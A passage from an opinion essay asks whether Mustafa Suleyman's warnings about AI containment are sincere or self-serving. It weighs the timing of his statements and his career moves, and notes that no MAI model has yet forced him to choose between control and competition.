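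The order of events counts against the simplest version of this accusation. Suleyman published his book on containment before he joined Microsoft, and he warned about the technology while raising money to build it. He had also clashed with Google over a military project when silence would have been easier. But warnings can help a founder by making his product sound powerful and making him seem responsible. Both explanations could be true, since Suleyman may sincerely hold views that also suit his job.

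His public statements aren't enough to determine how much each explanation contributes. They do show that he kept worrying about control after he changed employers, but became more enthusiastic about building the most advanced AI when his contract allowed it. His priorities would be clearer if, for example, he shelved a model that could have beaten Microsoft's competitors because he doubted that people could control it. So far, no MAI model seems to have been strong enough for him to face that choice.
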